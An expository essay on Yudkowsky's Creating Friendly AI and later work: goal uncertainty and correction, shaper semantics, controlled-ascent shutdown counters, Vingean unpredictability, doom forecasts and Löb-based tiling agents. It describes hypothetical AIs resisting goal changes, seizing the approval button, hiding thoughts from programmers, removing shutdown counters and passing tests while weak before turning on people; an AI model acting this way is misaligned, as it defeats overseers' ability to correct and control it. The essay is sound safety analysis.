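To see how this works, suppose that the programmers wrote down goal A, but there is a small chance that they made a mistake and meant a different goal, B. The AI gives A a probability of 0.95 and B a probability of 0.05. The programmers then say "we meant B". Whichever goal is right, they report it correctly 98 per cent of the time and name the other one 2 per cent of the time. There are two ways in which the AI could have heard this report:

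- B is right and the report is correct: 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049.
- A is right and the report is mistaken: 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that B is right is now

0.049 / (0.049 + 0.019) ≈ 0.72.

One sentence from the programmers has raised the probability that B is the right goal from 5 per cent to 72 per cent. If acting on the right goal is worth 1 and acting on the wrong one is worth 0, the AI should now act on B. A second report, with errors independent of those in the first, would raise the probability to over 99 per cent.

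An agent with A as its fixed goal would not respond this way. Even if it were quite certain that the programmers had meant B, it would treat that only as a fact about them. Changing its goal to B would lead to less A, so it would resist the change, as the AI with three goals did.

The uncertain AI also has a reason to welcome correction before any arrives. It has a 95 per cent chance of being right if it acts on A without asking, and a 98 per cent chance if it asks and follows the answer. It would therefore be worse off, by its own standards, if it silenced the programmers or made itself impossible to modify. Yudkowsky argued more generally that uncertainty about the goal doesn't change most choices, because it affects every option equally, but that it matters when an action would cut the AI off from further information about the goal.

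This reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident. With the same 98 per cent accuracy, a single report can make B more probable than A only if the AI already gave B more than a 2 per cent chance. If it gave B a 0.1 per cent chance, the report would raise this to only about 5 per cent. The AI would go ahead with A whatever the programmers said, so asking them once would be a waste of time. High stakes can partly offset this, because even a 5 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster justifies a delay. But an AI that had become extremely confident for a bad reason would be about as hard to correct as one with a fixed goal.

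Yudkowsky's own figures gave the programmers more influence. In his example, the AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly, but the programmers say it is not. He assumed that they would object to a Friendly action only once in 10,000 cases, so their objection makes the AI 99.9 per cent sure that the action is unFriendly. He pointed out that the result depends mostly on how unlikely the programmers would be to object if the action were Friendly.

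### Why the AI should believe its programmers

The calculation takes the accuracy of the reports as given. People usually judge a source's accuracy by checking it against the world, as they might compare a forecast with the weather. An AI could check the programmers' factual claims this way, but it has no independent view of Friendliness to compare with what they tell it about its goals. At first it believes they are reliable because they said so. Yudkowsky called this circularity "both irreducible and real" but did not think it fatal. If the programmers are in fact reliable, the AI loses nothing by believing them.

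Creating Friendly AI accepted that there was a limit to how far an AI could trust its programmers. Untrustworthy programmers would also say they were trustworthy, so programmers' assurances could not remove a suspicion the AI had formed on other grounds. Suppose the AI reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers' biases have inflated all their statements. It will then never be more than 99.8 per cent sure of anything for which it has only their word. Exaggerating would not help the programmers either. If they claim to be 99 per cent certain of a hundred statements and five turn out to be wrong, the AI will learn to read "99 per cent" as 95.

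Yudkowsky made honesty toward the AI a technical requirement because a deliberate lie would do much more damage than an honest mistake. A mistake about one question is little evidence against the programmers' other answers, but programmers who lie to an AI may also have lied about how to detect lies. If the AI caught them lying about something basic, it might have to doubt nearly everything they had taught it.

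He also warned that calling a number a probability doesn't make it one. Suppose an AI has several goals of different strengths, and the strengths change whenever a programmer types certain words. Its designers could call the strengths probabilities, but the AI's real goal might be to get those words typed, which would give it a reason to take control of the keyboard. The example of A and B works only if the AI treats the programmers' statement as evidence about something the statement doesn't determine.

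### Learning the reasons behind the programmers' answers

An AI with only external reference semantics would know what its programmers had told it but not why. It would have little basis for answering new questions, and it could not easily tell a considered judgement from a prejudice. Yudkowsky therefore wanted it to learn what he called "shapers", the principles and habits of thought that lead people to their moral conclusions.

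Creating Friendly AI gives the example of someone proposing that the AI give half as much weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P. Most listeners would reject this immediately because they could see no reason for it. If pressed, they would say that all people are morally equal. That answer rests on a more general principle that anyone who wants to treat people differently should be able to point to a relevant difference between them. An AI that had learned this principle could judge the same proposal about the letter Q without asking again, which it could not do if it had stored only the answer about P.

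Shapers also let the AI correct its programmers. Yudkowsky imagined two political factions that fight over which side of the road cars should use, although both want to prevent accidents. Suppose a programmer from one faction tells an AI to send all cars to the left because she sincerely but wrongly believes this is safer. The AI could trace her instruction to a wish to save lives and a mistake about traffic. If it keeps the wish and corrects the mistake, it will send the cars to the right, and she should agree once she knows the facts.

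Yudkowsky proposed "anchors" for cases where people feel strongly that something is wrong but cannot fully explain why. The AI would record the judgement and note that its causes were partly unknown. If the programmers' argument for it later proved fallacious, the AI would not immediately drop the judgement, because there might be a good reason that they had failed to put into words. It would look for that reason by questioning them or by reasoning about how people think. He advised programmers not to attach anchors to everything they were nervous about, since the AI would work out that it was learning about their nervousness.

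He hoped that this method, called shaper/anchor semantics, would make the result depend less on who had programmed the AI. People who have to justify themselves usually appeal to principles that their audience shares, so two AIs that learned these justifications from different people should end up more alike than those people were. Ultimately he wanted the AI to rely on what all humans have in common. He expected selfish desires to cancel out, because each person's favour that person, while the desire for fairness would add up across the species.

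This works less well for attitudes that most people share and that harm those who have no say. If nearly everyone is indifferent to the suffering of farm animals, for example, there are few opposing attitudes to cancel out that indifference. The AI would have to find a deeper principle that people also share, such as that treating two beings differently requires a relevant difference between them, and decide that it outweighs the common attitude. Yudkowsky intended deeper shapers to correct shallower ones in this way, but he gave no rule for telling which were deeper.

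### Asking whether the process itself went wrong

The programmers might also make a mistake in the machinery meant to correct their mistakes. They might give the AI the wrong method for learning from them, or fail to think of something as basic as shapers. Yudkowsky intended causal validity semantics to let the AI repair such mistakes as well.

In Creating Friendly AI, the AI treats itself as the product of a chain of causes. The programmers' intentions led them to write certain code, which produces the AI's behaviour. Something can interfere at any point. If a person means to type "friendly" and a stray letter makes it "friqendly", she deletes the letter, because it got there by accident and she has no reason to think it improves the word. The AI would treat a bug in the same way, or a goal system that fails to do what its designers thought it would do. It tries to work out what the chain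 would have produced without the interference, and rewrites itself to match.

*Creating Friendly AI* gives the AI's source code no special authority. A line of code is evidence that some programmer thought the AI should have that line. Yudkowsky observed that if programmers wrote a craving for ice cream into a mature AI's code, the craving would last only if the AI would also have acquired it from being told that it ought to have one.

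External reference semantics would let the AI learn that the programmers meant B when they wrote A. Causal validity semantics would also let it learn that the programmers should never have used its present method of deciding between A and B. If a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a completely different philosophy, Yudkowsky wanted an AI built to his own design to recognise that it should have followed that book instead, and to rebuild itself.

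To judge its own origins, the AI needs some idea of what makes a cause good. Yudkowsky began with the rule that effects cannot have greater validity than their causes, which he thought most people accept intuitively. Goals that came from a lie or a typing error would be suspect under this rule. But the programmers got their values from their upbringing and from evolution, and evolution goes back to chemicals that had no values. If the AI applied the rule all the way back, it would have to reject every goal, including the goal that gave it a reason to apply the rule.

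An objective morality would solve the problem by providing a valid starting point. Yudkowsky had relied on one in his earlier interim goal system, and he still thought one might exist and wanted the AI to be ready for it. In case there was none, he proposed "renormalization", in which the AI uses its principles as a whole to judge each principle and the history that produced it. No single principle could justify itself. If somebody slipped in an arbitrary rule against people called P, the other principles would not support it and the AI would remove it.

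This review could remove a bad rule from a mostly good set of principles, but it would not turn a bad set into a good one. Principles that consistently favoured one nation over all others might pass, since none of them would conflict with the rest. Yudkowsky conceded that the AI would probably need some correct moral content to start with. He concluded that an AI with this structure and enough such content could handle any moral problem that a human could, but in April 2001 he called this conclusion fairly recent and "still very tentative".

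### Planning for what nobody can foresee

Although Yudkowsky was designing goals to last beyond the Singularity, he still held part of Vinge's view. Near the end of *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that there is "a core of unknowability at the center of the Singularity", and that some of the problems there might be as far beyond human anticipation as the stock market is beyond a dog's. He wanted to send ahead a mind that would deal with those problems at least as well, and as unselfishly, as any human could, rather than try to list them himself.

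Since he could not know how the AI would reach that point, he planned for the hardest conditions he could think of. He compared this to building a toll bridge. A cautious investor assumes that half the expected traffic will use the bridge, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy lorries. A cautious forecast about AI can likewise be a reckless basis for designing one:

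| | Cautious as a forecast | Cautious as a basis for design |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of takeoff | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Human help while the AI changes | The AI needs it | Nobody can count on giving it |
| The AI's power | It has to cooperate with people to survive | It has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| A serious fault in the first version | Someone switches the AI off | There is no second chance |

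Yudkowsky also told designers to assume faulty hardware, an AI that could hide its thoughts, and programmers who had made fundamental philosophical errors. He recognized that a designer could take these assumptions too far. He was not sure that anything the programmers had done would survive if the program that first began rapid self-improvement was stupid enough.

Some of the safeguards depend on the AI doubting its own future judgement. If a later version decided to hide something from the programmers, it might have a good reason, but Yudkowsky thought it much more likely that something had gone wrong with it. The present AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to help build safeguards that its later self could not defeat, such as a permanent, human-readable record of its thoughts. It might recommend safeguards for another untested AI for the same reason.

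Yudkowsky proposed "wisdom tournaments" to prepare the AI for surprises. After solving a problem, the AI would imagine facing it again without the knowledge that had helped it the first time, and perhaps with false information or damaged reasoning. If the imagined version failed, the AI would look for a general improvement that would have helped it succeed. Running a deliberately damaged AI as a separate program would be dangerous because it might turn hostile and escape. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI instead simulate the damaged version inside its own thoughts and watch it closely, but he admitted he was not sure how to solve this problem.

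A sudden takeoff could come before the programmers had finished any of this. Whether one is possible depends on the AI's computing power and its ability to rewrite itself, not on how much the programmers have taught it about Friendliness. Yudkowsky thought Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk when he first switched on Eurisko, because nothing in the program would have guided it if it had taken off. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists had at least calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

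He wanted every self-improving program, however primitive, to have a brake, which he called "controlled ascent". If a program normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, a counter could work like this:

1. After 50,000 improvements that no programmer has reviewed, the program stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers.
2. If the count still reaches 51,000, the program saves its state and shuts down.
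3. If it reaches 51,050, separate emergency code forces a shutdown.

The program would have to check the counter after every improvement, because much could happen in an hour. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the counter would miss a takeoff made up of a few very large improvements. The mechanism would also work only for a fairly simple AI, since a more advanced one would notice it and might remove it as a fault. An advanced AI would have to want to pause, so the programmers would explain that growing too far without guidance might make it unFriendly, and that beyond a certain point further growth would therefore count against its supergoal. He thought the AI could accept a temporary delay on these grounds but not a permanent one.

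For an AI too primitive to understand any explanation, *Creating Friendly AI* suggested leaving one anyway, in plain English, with a note saying "In case of Singularity, break glass". If the program suddenly became intelligent, it could read what its makers had been trying to do. According to the paper, a Friendliness supergoal, external reference semantics and a counter together gave even such an AI "a nonzero chance" of coming through a takeoff safely.

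If the takeoff continued, the AI would eventually understand its programmers well enough to predict whatever they might tell it, a point Yudkowsky called the Bayesian Boundary. Evidence changes a belief only if it is at least partly unexpected, so the programmers could no longer teach the AI anything by speaking. He wanted it to act on what they *would* say for good reasons. In the earlier example, the AI would take account of "we meant B" without waiting to hear it. But if its model of the programmers wrongly predicted that they would say "A", it would have no reason of its own to ask. The programmers could correct it only if it still listened to them when it expected to learn nothing, so everything that made it ask the right questions would already have to be in place.

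### What the design had to get right in advance

The AI in the example of A and B recovers from a mistake in its written goal only because several other things are correct. It has to consider B, since no report can raise the probability of a goal it has never thought of. It has to trust the right people to about the right degree. Most importantly, it has to treat A and B as hypotheses about what is good for people. Suppose it instead treats them as hypotheses about what will make the programmers press a button marked "approve". It will still ask questions and accept corrections politely, and the programmers will see no difference as long as they press the button only when it has done well. But the difference may be fatal once the AI is powerful enough to control the button.

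Once the AI wants button presses, the argument for goal stability works against the programmers. The AI can predict that a version of itself that cared about people would produce fewer presses, so it will protect its mistaken goal. Causal validity semantics is meant to catch errors this deep, but it works only if the AI already regards a difference between its goal and its programmers' intentions as something to repair. If the programmers got that part wrong, another layer of correction would have the same problem.

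Yudkowsky had no procedure for checking that these parts were right. *Creating Friendly AI* contains diagrams and worked probabilities but no runnable program. He warned that the boxes in his diagrams stood for complicated bodies of memory and experience, and resembled an AI's thoughts only as a flowchart resembles a programmer's. He did not prove his main claims either. He wrote that he believed his method of learning from failed actions was "mathematically consistent under reflection", meaning roughly that an AI would not choose differently if it also took its possible later attempts into account. He said he could not be bothered to prove this, and offered to name anyone who did. Researchers at the same institute later looked for proofs that an AI could rely on when it builds a successor.

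Testing would have been difficult even with a working program. Yudkowsky expected shapers to be of little use to an AI until it was highly intelligent, and said a hard takeoff might become possible before anybody could check whether the AI had learned them properly. He expected the design to improve with use, and to "support a bit more weight" once it had "been around for a year or two" and people were building research systems with it.

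## Predicting a result without predicting the actions that lead to it

People may be able to predict what an agent will achieve even when they can't predict what it will do. *Creating Friendly AI* relied on that distinction, but Yudkowsky didn't state it clearly until later.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, used a game of chess against a stronger player to explain how someone can predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. He could predict that he would lose, but not exactly where his opponent would move, because anyone who could predict that would be at least as strong a player. He added that when he is at his most creative, his actions are hardest to predict, but their consequences are easiest to predict for anyone who knows his goals.

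### Which part of Vinge's thesis the argument supports

The following year, in the classification that Chalmers later cited, Yudkowsky (2007) gave each of the three schools of thought about the Singularity a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim":

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
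| Event horizon | Minds more intelligent than humans will make the future different in kind | The future after such minds exist is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can make themselves more intelligent still | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence arrives |

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims supported one another but that the strong claims tended to conflict. Someone who extends the present rate of improvement in computer chips to 2099, for example, is trying to outguess superhuman minds, which the strong event horizon claim rules out. The forecast also assumes that progress will continue at a human pace, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim. Yudkowsky placed himself in the intelligence explosion school. He could still agree with Vinge that the future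 would be different in kind, but not that it was absolutely unpredictable.

The argument he gave for the strong event horizon claim uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997:

1. Suppose you could always predict which move Deep Blue would make.
2. You could then make that move yourself whenever you were in the same position.
3. You would therefore play chess at least as well as Deep Blue.
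4. You don't play that well, so you can't always predict its moves.

The second step works because you can copy a move once you have predicted it, which you can't do with a result. Knowing that Deep Blue will beat you doesn't tell you how to beat anyone else, so it doesn't make you a better player. The argument therefore doesn't show that results are unpredictable. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* makes the same objection, and adds that the predictions needed for Friendly AI tend to be about results.

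Even for moves, the argument proves only that you must sometimes fail to predict them. A beginner can often see that a strong player is about to deliver checkmate. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a website that Yudkowsky helped to write, restricts the conclusion to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people without a machine's help. A reader objected there that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. They could, but the answer would come far too late to be useful, as in Yudkowsky's dispute with Sullivan.

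### What a chess player can and cannot foresee

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on the difference. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If d is 800, this comes to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Now suppose that the stronger player makes 40 moves and that you have an even chance of guessing each one, which is generous if you are the weaker player. The chance that you guess them all is (½)^40, or about one in a trillion. You can be nearly certain who will win and have practically no chance of foreseeing the game, because an enormous number of different games end with the same winner.

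In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what he could mean by calling Kasparov a better chess player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky did not play well enough to tell their styles apart. In any position, he would predict the same move for both players, the best one he could find himself. But he expected Kasparov to win, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against that belief. He therefore had a belief about the result that went beyond his guesses about the moves.

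The moves determine the result, so it seems puzzling that anyone could predict the result without predicting the moves. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, which he had posted the day before, Yudkowsky dealt with this puzzle by imagining a player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves. Arbital has a version called RandomBlue, which picks moves according to someone's guesses about what Deep Blue would play.

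Suppose that there are 20 legal moves at each turn and that only one of them keeps a winning position. You can't tell which one, so you give each move a 5 per cent chance of being played, whether a strong engine or RandomBlue is playing. The engine nearly always finds the right move. RandomBlue has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it, and a 1 in 400 chance of finding it twice in a row. You should therefore expect the engine to win and RandomBlue to lose, even though you are equally unsure of their next moves.

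If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed, and you should now expect a worse result for yourself, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

A predictable result does not prove intelligence, however. One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, but you can still predict that you will win. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a pinball, which always ends up in the hole at the bottom even though nobody can calculate its path.

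Another reader compared Yudkowsky's examples to a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat does whatever brings the temperature back to 20°C. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know, he can't predict a single turn, but he can predict where they will end up. If roadworks close a street, the friend will take another one, whereas a pinball that meets a barrier stops. Arbital calls our position with respect to such agents Vingean uncertainty: the more capable we think an agent is, the less sure we are of its actions and the surer we are of their result.

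### What the inference needs

Yudkowsky noted that he had to know something about his friend. The friend must want him to catch the flight, and must be a good enough planner, with enough knowledge of the city, to get him there. A third requirement is easy to overlook in this example because the passenger wants only to arrive on time. In general, the inference needs three things:

- We know what the agent is aiming at.
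- The agent is able to get it.
- Getting it settles the features of the result that we care about.

Let p be the probability that we are right about the aim, q the probability that an agent with that aim achieves it, and r the probability that achieving it brings about the feature we have in mind. The probability of that feature is then at least

p × q × r.

In the chess example, p and r are practically 1 and q is 0.99. If all three were 0.9, the product would be 0.73. Making an agent more intelligent should raise q, but doesn't by itself raise p or r.

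Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves. Without that kind of access, people have to infer an agent's aim from what it has done. Arbital suggests finding a compact description of the results the agent has produced so far and expecting future results to fit it. But several aims may fit the same record. A taxi driver who has delivered every passenger safely may care about the passengers or about the fares, and nobody can tell which until a passenger can't pay.

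A mistake about an agent's aim also becomes more serious as the agent becomes more capable. If the friend driving you to the airport secretly wants you to stay in town, being a good planner makes your friend more likely to get you there too late for your flight.

We can predict some things about an agent even if we know nothing about its goal. Arbital argues that if people found a huge alien machine, they could guess that its superconducting cables were there to carry electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for. Many goals require energy, so an intelligent agent will probably gather it. But to know whether we would welcome the result, we usually need to know the agent's goal as well as its means.

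Knowing what an agent wants helps us predict the result only if the agent can get it. In 1996 everyone knew that Deep Blue was trying to win, but it lost its first match against Kasparov by 4 points to 2. It won the rematch the next year by only 3½ to 2½, according to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026). Knowing an agent's aim helps little when its opponent is about as strong. The same would apply to two superintelligences that wanted incompatible things.

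Some goals are also impossible for any player. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful child, because the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence, although its author would bet their life savings on the program AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together.

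Ability in one domain may not carry over to another. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, pointed out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence would by definition be capable in many domains, but its advantage over people would depend on how far anything can surpass us at predicting and influencing the world. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* treats this as an open question on which researchers disagree.

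"Kasparov wins" describes a vast number of possible final positions. Any of them is acceptable if you care only about who wins, but if you also hope that your queen will survive, you can infer very little about that from the prediction.

An agent can therefore achieve exactly the result we predicted and still surprise us badly by how it does so. In the 1990s the computer scientist Karl Sims used simulated evolution to produce virtual creatures that moved quickly over land. Some of them grew tall and fell over, which gave them a high speed during the fall. Someone could have correctly predicted that the creatures would score well on speed while wrongly expecting them to walk or run. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a much worse case, in which an AI turns the solar system into computers to prove a theorem. Its programmers could have correctly predicted that it would look for a proof very effectively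 without foreseeing that it would do this.

In such cases q is high and r is low. A goal that covers everything people care about, such as "do what is good for people", would make r close to 1 by definition. But p would become harder to establish, because it is much harder to check that a machine really has this goal than that it is trying to win at chess. A narrow, measurable goal makes p easier to establish but lowers r. Yudkowsky chose a broad goal in 2001, which is why his design needed so much machinery for correcting the AI's idea of it.

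### Yampolskiy's case that unpredictability limits safety

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, generalized the Deep Blue argument into a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI*. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. Yampolskiy concluded that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", and he repeated the proof a year later in *On Controllability of AI*.

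The proof covers only specific actions. Yampolskiy agreed that people can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps, and gave Deep Blue as an example. He therefore needed a further argument to get from unpredictable actions to unsafe results. He observed that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority are unsafe, most with harmful side effects. We can't predict which path a superintelligence will take, even if we know which state it is heading for.

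The number of bad paths matters only if the agent's aims don't distinguish them from good ones. It would be alarming if the superintelligence chose its path the way RandomBlue chooses its moves. A passenger going to the airport doesn't worry that most possible routes cross somebody's garden, because the driver also wants to avoid gardens. If the agent's aims leave out something people care about, Yampolskiy is right that knowing the destination is no protection. The problem is then a low r, and a better goal would reduce that problem even if the agent's actions remained just as hard to predict.

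He also appealed to results from computer science. Rice's theorem, for example, implies that no general method can decide whether any given program will ever produce a particular output. But the theorem only rules out methods that have to work for every program. Programmers can still deliberately write a program simple enough for them to prove what it will do. The theorem doesn't settle whether they can do this for anything as complicated as an advanced AI.

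Yampolskiy himself cited evidence that a larger pattern can be predictable even when its details are not. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In some of them, nobody can find the exact state of the grid at a later time without running every step. Yet they built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without the small-scale details.

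His argument does hold against some safeguards. A list of forbidden actions will have gaps if the AI can think of actions that the list's writers could not. Requiring a person to approve each action is not much better if the person can't tell what the action will lead to. Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for the extreme case, in which an agent can win by means that people would not understand even if they glimpsed them beforehand. Someone who accepts this can't rely on checking what the AI does, which is a reason to work on its aims, as Yudkowsky did.

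Nobody could make an AI 100 per cent safe, since p, q and r will never all be exactly 1. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never collapse either, but they can still tell a strong bridge from a weak one. Yampolskiy similarly concluded that people can still strive for safer AI because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

### A forecast of disaster

In 2001 Yudkowsky used predictions about results to argue that a good goal could lead to a good future. By 2025 he was using them to forecast that everyone would die if anybody built a superintelligence with anything like current methods. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, makes this argument.

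The book's introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" (Yudkowsky and Soares, *Resources for Introduction*). Quirk quotes two of its easy calls in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* The first is that if you buy a lottery ticket tomorrow, you will almost certainly not win, though nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up. The second is that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will go.

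The book's online supplement also answers the question *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* with the example of the chess engine Stockfish 17. The authors can't predict its moves, but they can predict that it would beat them. The book includes a long story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. *Resources for Part II*, another page of the supplement, says the story isn't a prediction, because a series of choices soon becomes very unlikely as a whole, even if each one is plausible. The authors regard only the ending as predictable.

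But Stockfish and the lottery ticket are predictable for different reasons. We can predict that Stockfish will win because we know its goal, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what a superintelligence's goals would be. According to Kraus's (2025) review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they argue that developers "grow" AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers in training, and that nobody can read the resulting goals from those numbers. They expect strange goals, just as evolution favoured organisms that reproduced and ended up with people who crave ice cream.

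They therefore replace the usual form of the first condition with the claim that nearly all the goals training might produce would give a superintelligence little reason to keep people around. This makes their forecast more like the lottery forecast, where almost every possible draw has the same consequence for you.

This kind of forecast requires some knowledge of how likely each possibility is. Lottery organisers take care to make every number equally likely, and physicists have good evidence about how molecules move. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how training selects goals. Even if most conceivable goals would be fatal, developers are not picking one at random. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, try clever test cases and make changes, and that AI companies need to build useful and lawful products. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a system can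 pass such tests while it is weak and behave differently once it is powerful enough to kill everyone. Kraus doubts that the two stages have to be so sharply separated. The fact that results are easier to predict than actions does not settle this disagreement.

The second condition is that the superintelligence could defeat humanity. The book compares the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power. Better security at AI companies and biological laboratories might block some of the routes that Sable takes, and by then there could be billions of other capable AI systems, some of them on our side. The objection about security is weaker, because a superintelligence might find a route that nobody had thought to block. Opponents of similar ability are a more serious obstacle, as when Deep Blue lost its 1996 match to Kasparov,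 if people can align the other AIs well enough to keep them from joining the superintelligence.

The third condition is that achieving the goal would involve everyone's death. A superintelligence indifferent to people might still kill them if it wanted as much matter and energy as possible, or if it expected them to interfere. But it might leave them alive if its goal took only modest resources to achieve, or if it cared about them slightly. The 2025 forecast therefore needs fairly confident answers to two questions Yudkowsky left open in 1998: whether superintelligences would need our atoms and whether they would value us.

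According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI. If that depended only on these three conditions, each equally likely to hold given the ones before it, each would need a probability of about 99.8 per cent. Yudkowsky would also have to be practically certain that somebody will build a superintelligence, which the title of the book leaves open.

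The danger is considerable even if the three conditions are in doubt. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticises the reasoning that AI will be fine because its future is completely uncertain. Someone who gave each condition an even chance, given the ones before it, would still have to accept at least a one-in-eight chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

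## Trusting a successor that cannot be simulated

A self-improving AI faces much the same difficulty as a human forecaster. Before it replaces itself with a more intelligent version, it has to judge what that version will achieve without being able to predict everything it will do. According to the argument for goal stability, the AI has a reason to refuse any replacement that would abandon its goals, but the argument doesn't give it a way to identify those replacements. *Creating Friendly AI* left that to the AI's judgement. About a decade later, researchers at MIRI began to ask what that judgement could be based on.

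### How small errors add up

Suppose that each rewrite has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the AI's goal, and that the AI rewrites itself 100 times. If the rewrites are independent, the chance that the goal survives them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

For the goal to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 rewrites, each rewrite must preserve it with probability x, where x¹⁰⁰ = 0.99. That makes x about 0.9999, which allows one failure in 10,000 rewrites. At 99 per cent per rewrite, the goal would have only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

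The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the AI checks every rewrite by the same method, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw and otherwise never fails. Each rewrite is still 99 per cent safe, and so is the whole series, because the AI takes the risk only once. Errors might also become rarer as the AI gets better at checking. If the chance of failure starts at 1 per cent and halves with each rewrite, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however long the series continues.

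The calculation also assumes that a lost goal stays lost, which is reasonable for a final goal.

People who need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, often use formal logic to verify a program. MIRI's technical agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, suggested that an AI might need something similar for dangerous changes to itself. A proof helps with compounding errors because its conclusion is certain if its assumptions are true, so a hundred proofs from the same assumptions don't introduce a hundred separate risks.

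Bill Hibbard objected in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because both start from assumed probabilities. He is right about the environment, but whether a new program chooses its actions by a certain rule depends partly on its code, and a proof can settle that part if the hardware runs the code correctly.

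### What the parent can know about its successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, and these approve similar agents in turn, repeating like tiles on a floor.

They required the parent to approve a successor without working out each of its actions beforehand. They called this the Vingean principle, and it rests on the same reasoning as the Deep Blue argument. Vinge's point about human forecasters thus became a condition for any realistic theory of self-improvement.

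In a 2015 MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares called reasoning that meets this condition "Vingean reflection." They argued that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, does not reflect the principle. In its simplest form, such an agent evaluates a plan by working out what it will do at every later stage, then working backwards to the present. It can't do this if a later stage contains a mind it can't simulate.

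The parent therefore has to reason about the successor's actions in general. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* states this as a rule that the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, as in "for every action the successor takes, the goal is met".

### Löb's theorem

The simplest agent for studying trust in a successor acts only when it has a proof. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they considered such an agent the best formal model then available of abstract reasoning about a successor.

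Let T be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, so T can express claims about what T itself proves. Write □φ for the claim "T proves φ". Most people who use T would accept □φ → φ, meaning that if T proves something, it is true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits when T can prove this:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

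The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that if φ is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom, and call the enlarged system T′.
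2. T′ proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true.
3. But if T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. T′ can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent.
5. "φ is false" thus contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

### Why the parent cannot approve its equal

Now consider a parent that takes an action b only if T proves Safe(b), the claim that the goal will be met if somebody takes action b. It wants to build a faster successor that uses the same rule and the same system T. The parent reasons as follows:

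1. The successor will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. So for any action b that the successor takes, □Safe(b) holds.
3. The parent wants to conclude that b really is safe. For this it needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b), for every action b that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if T also proves Safe(b).

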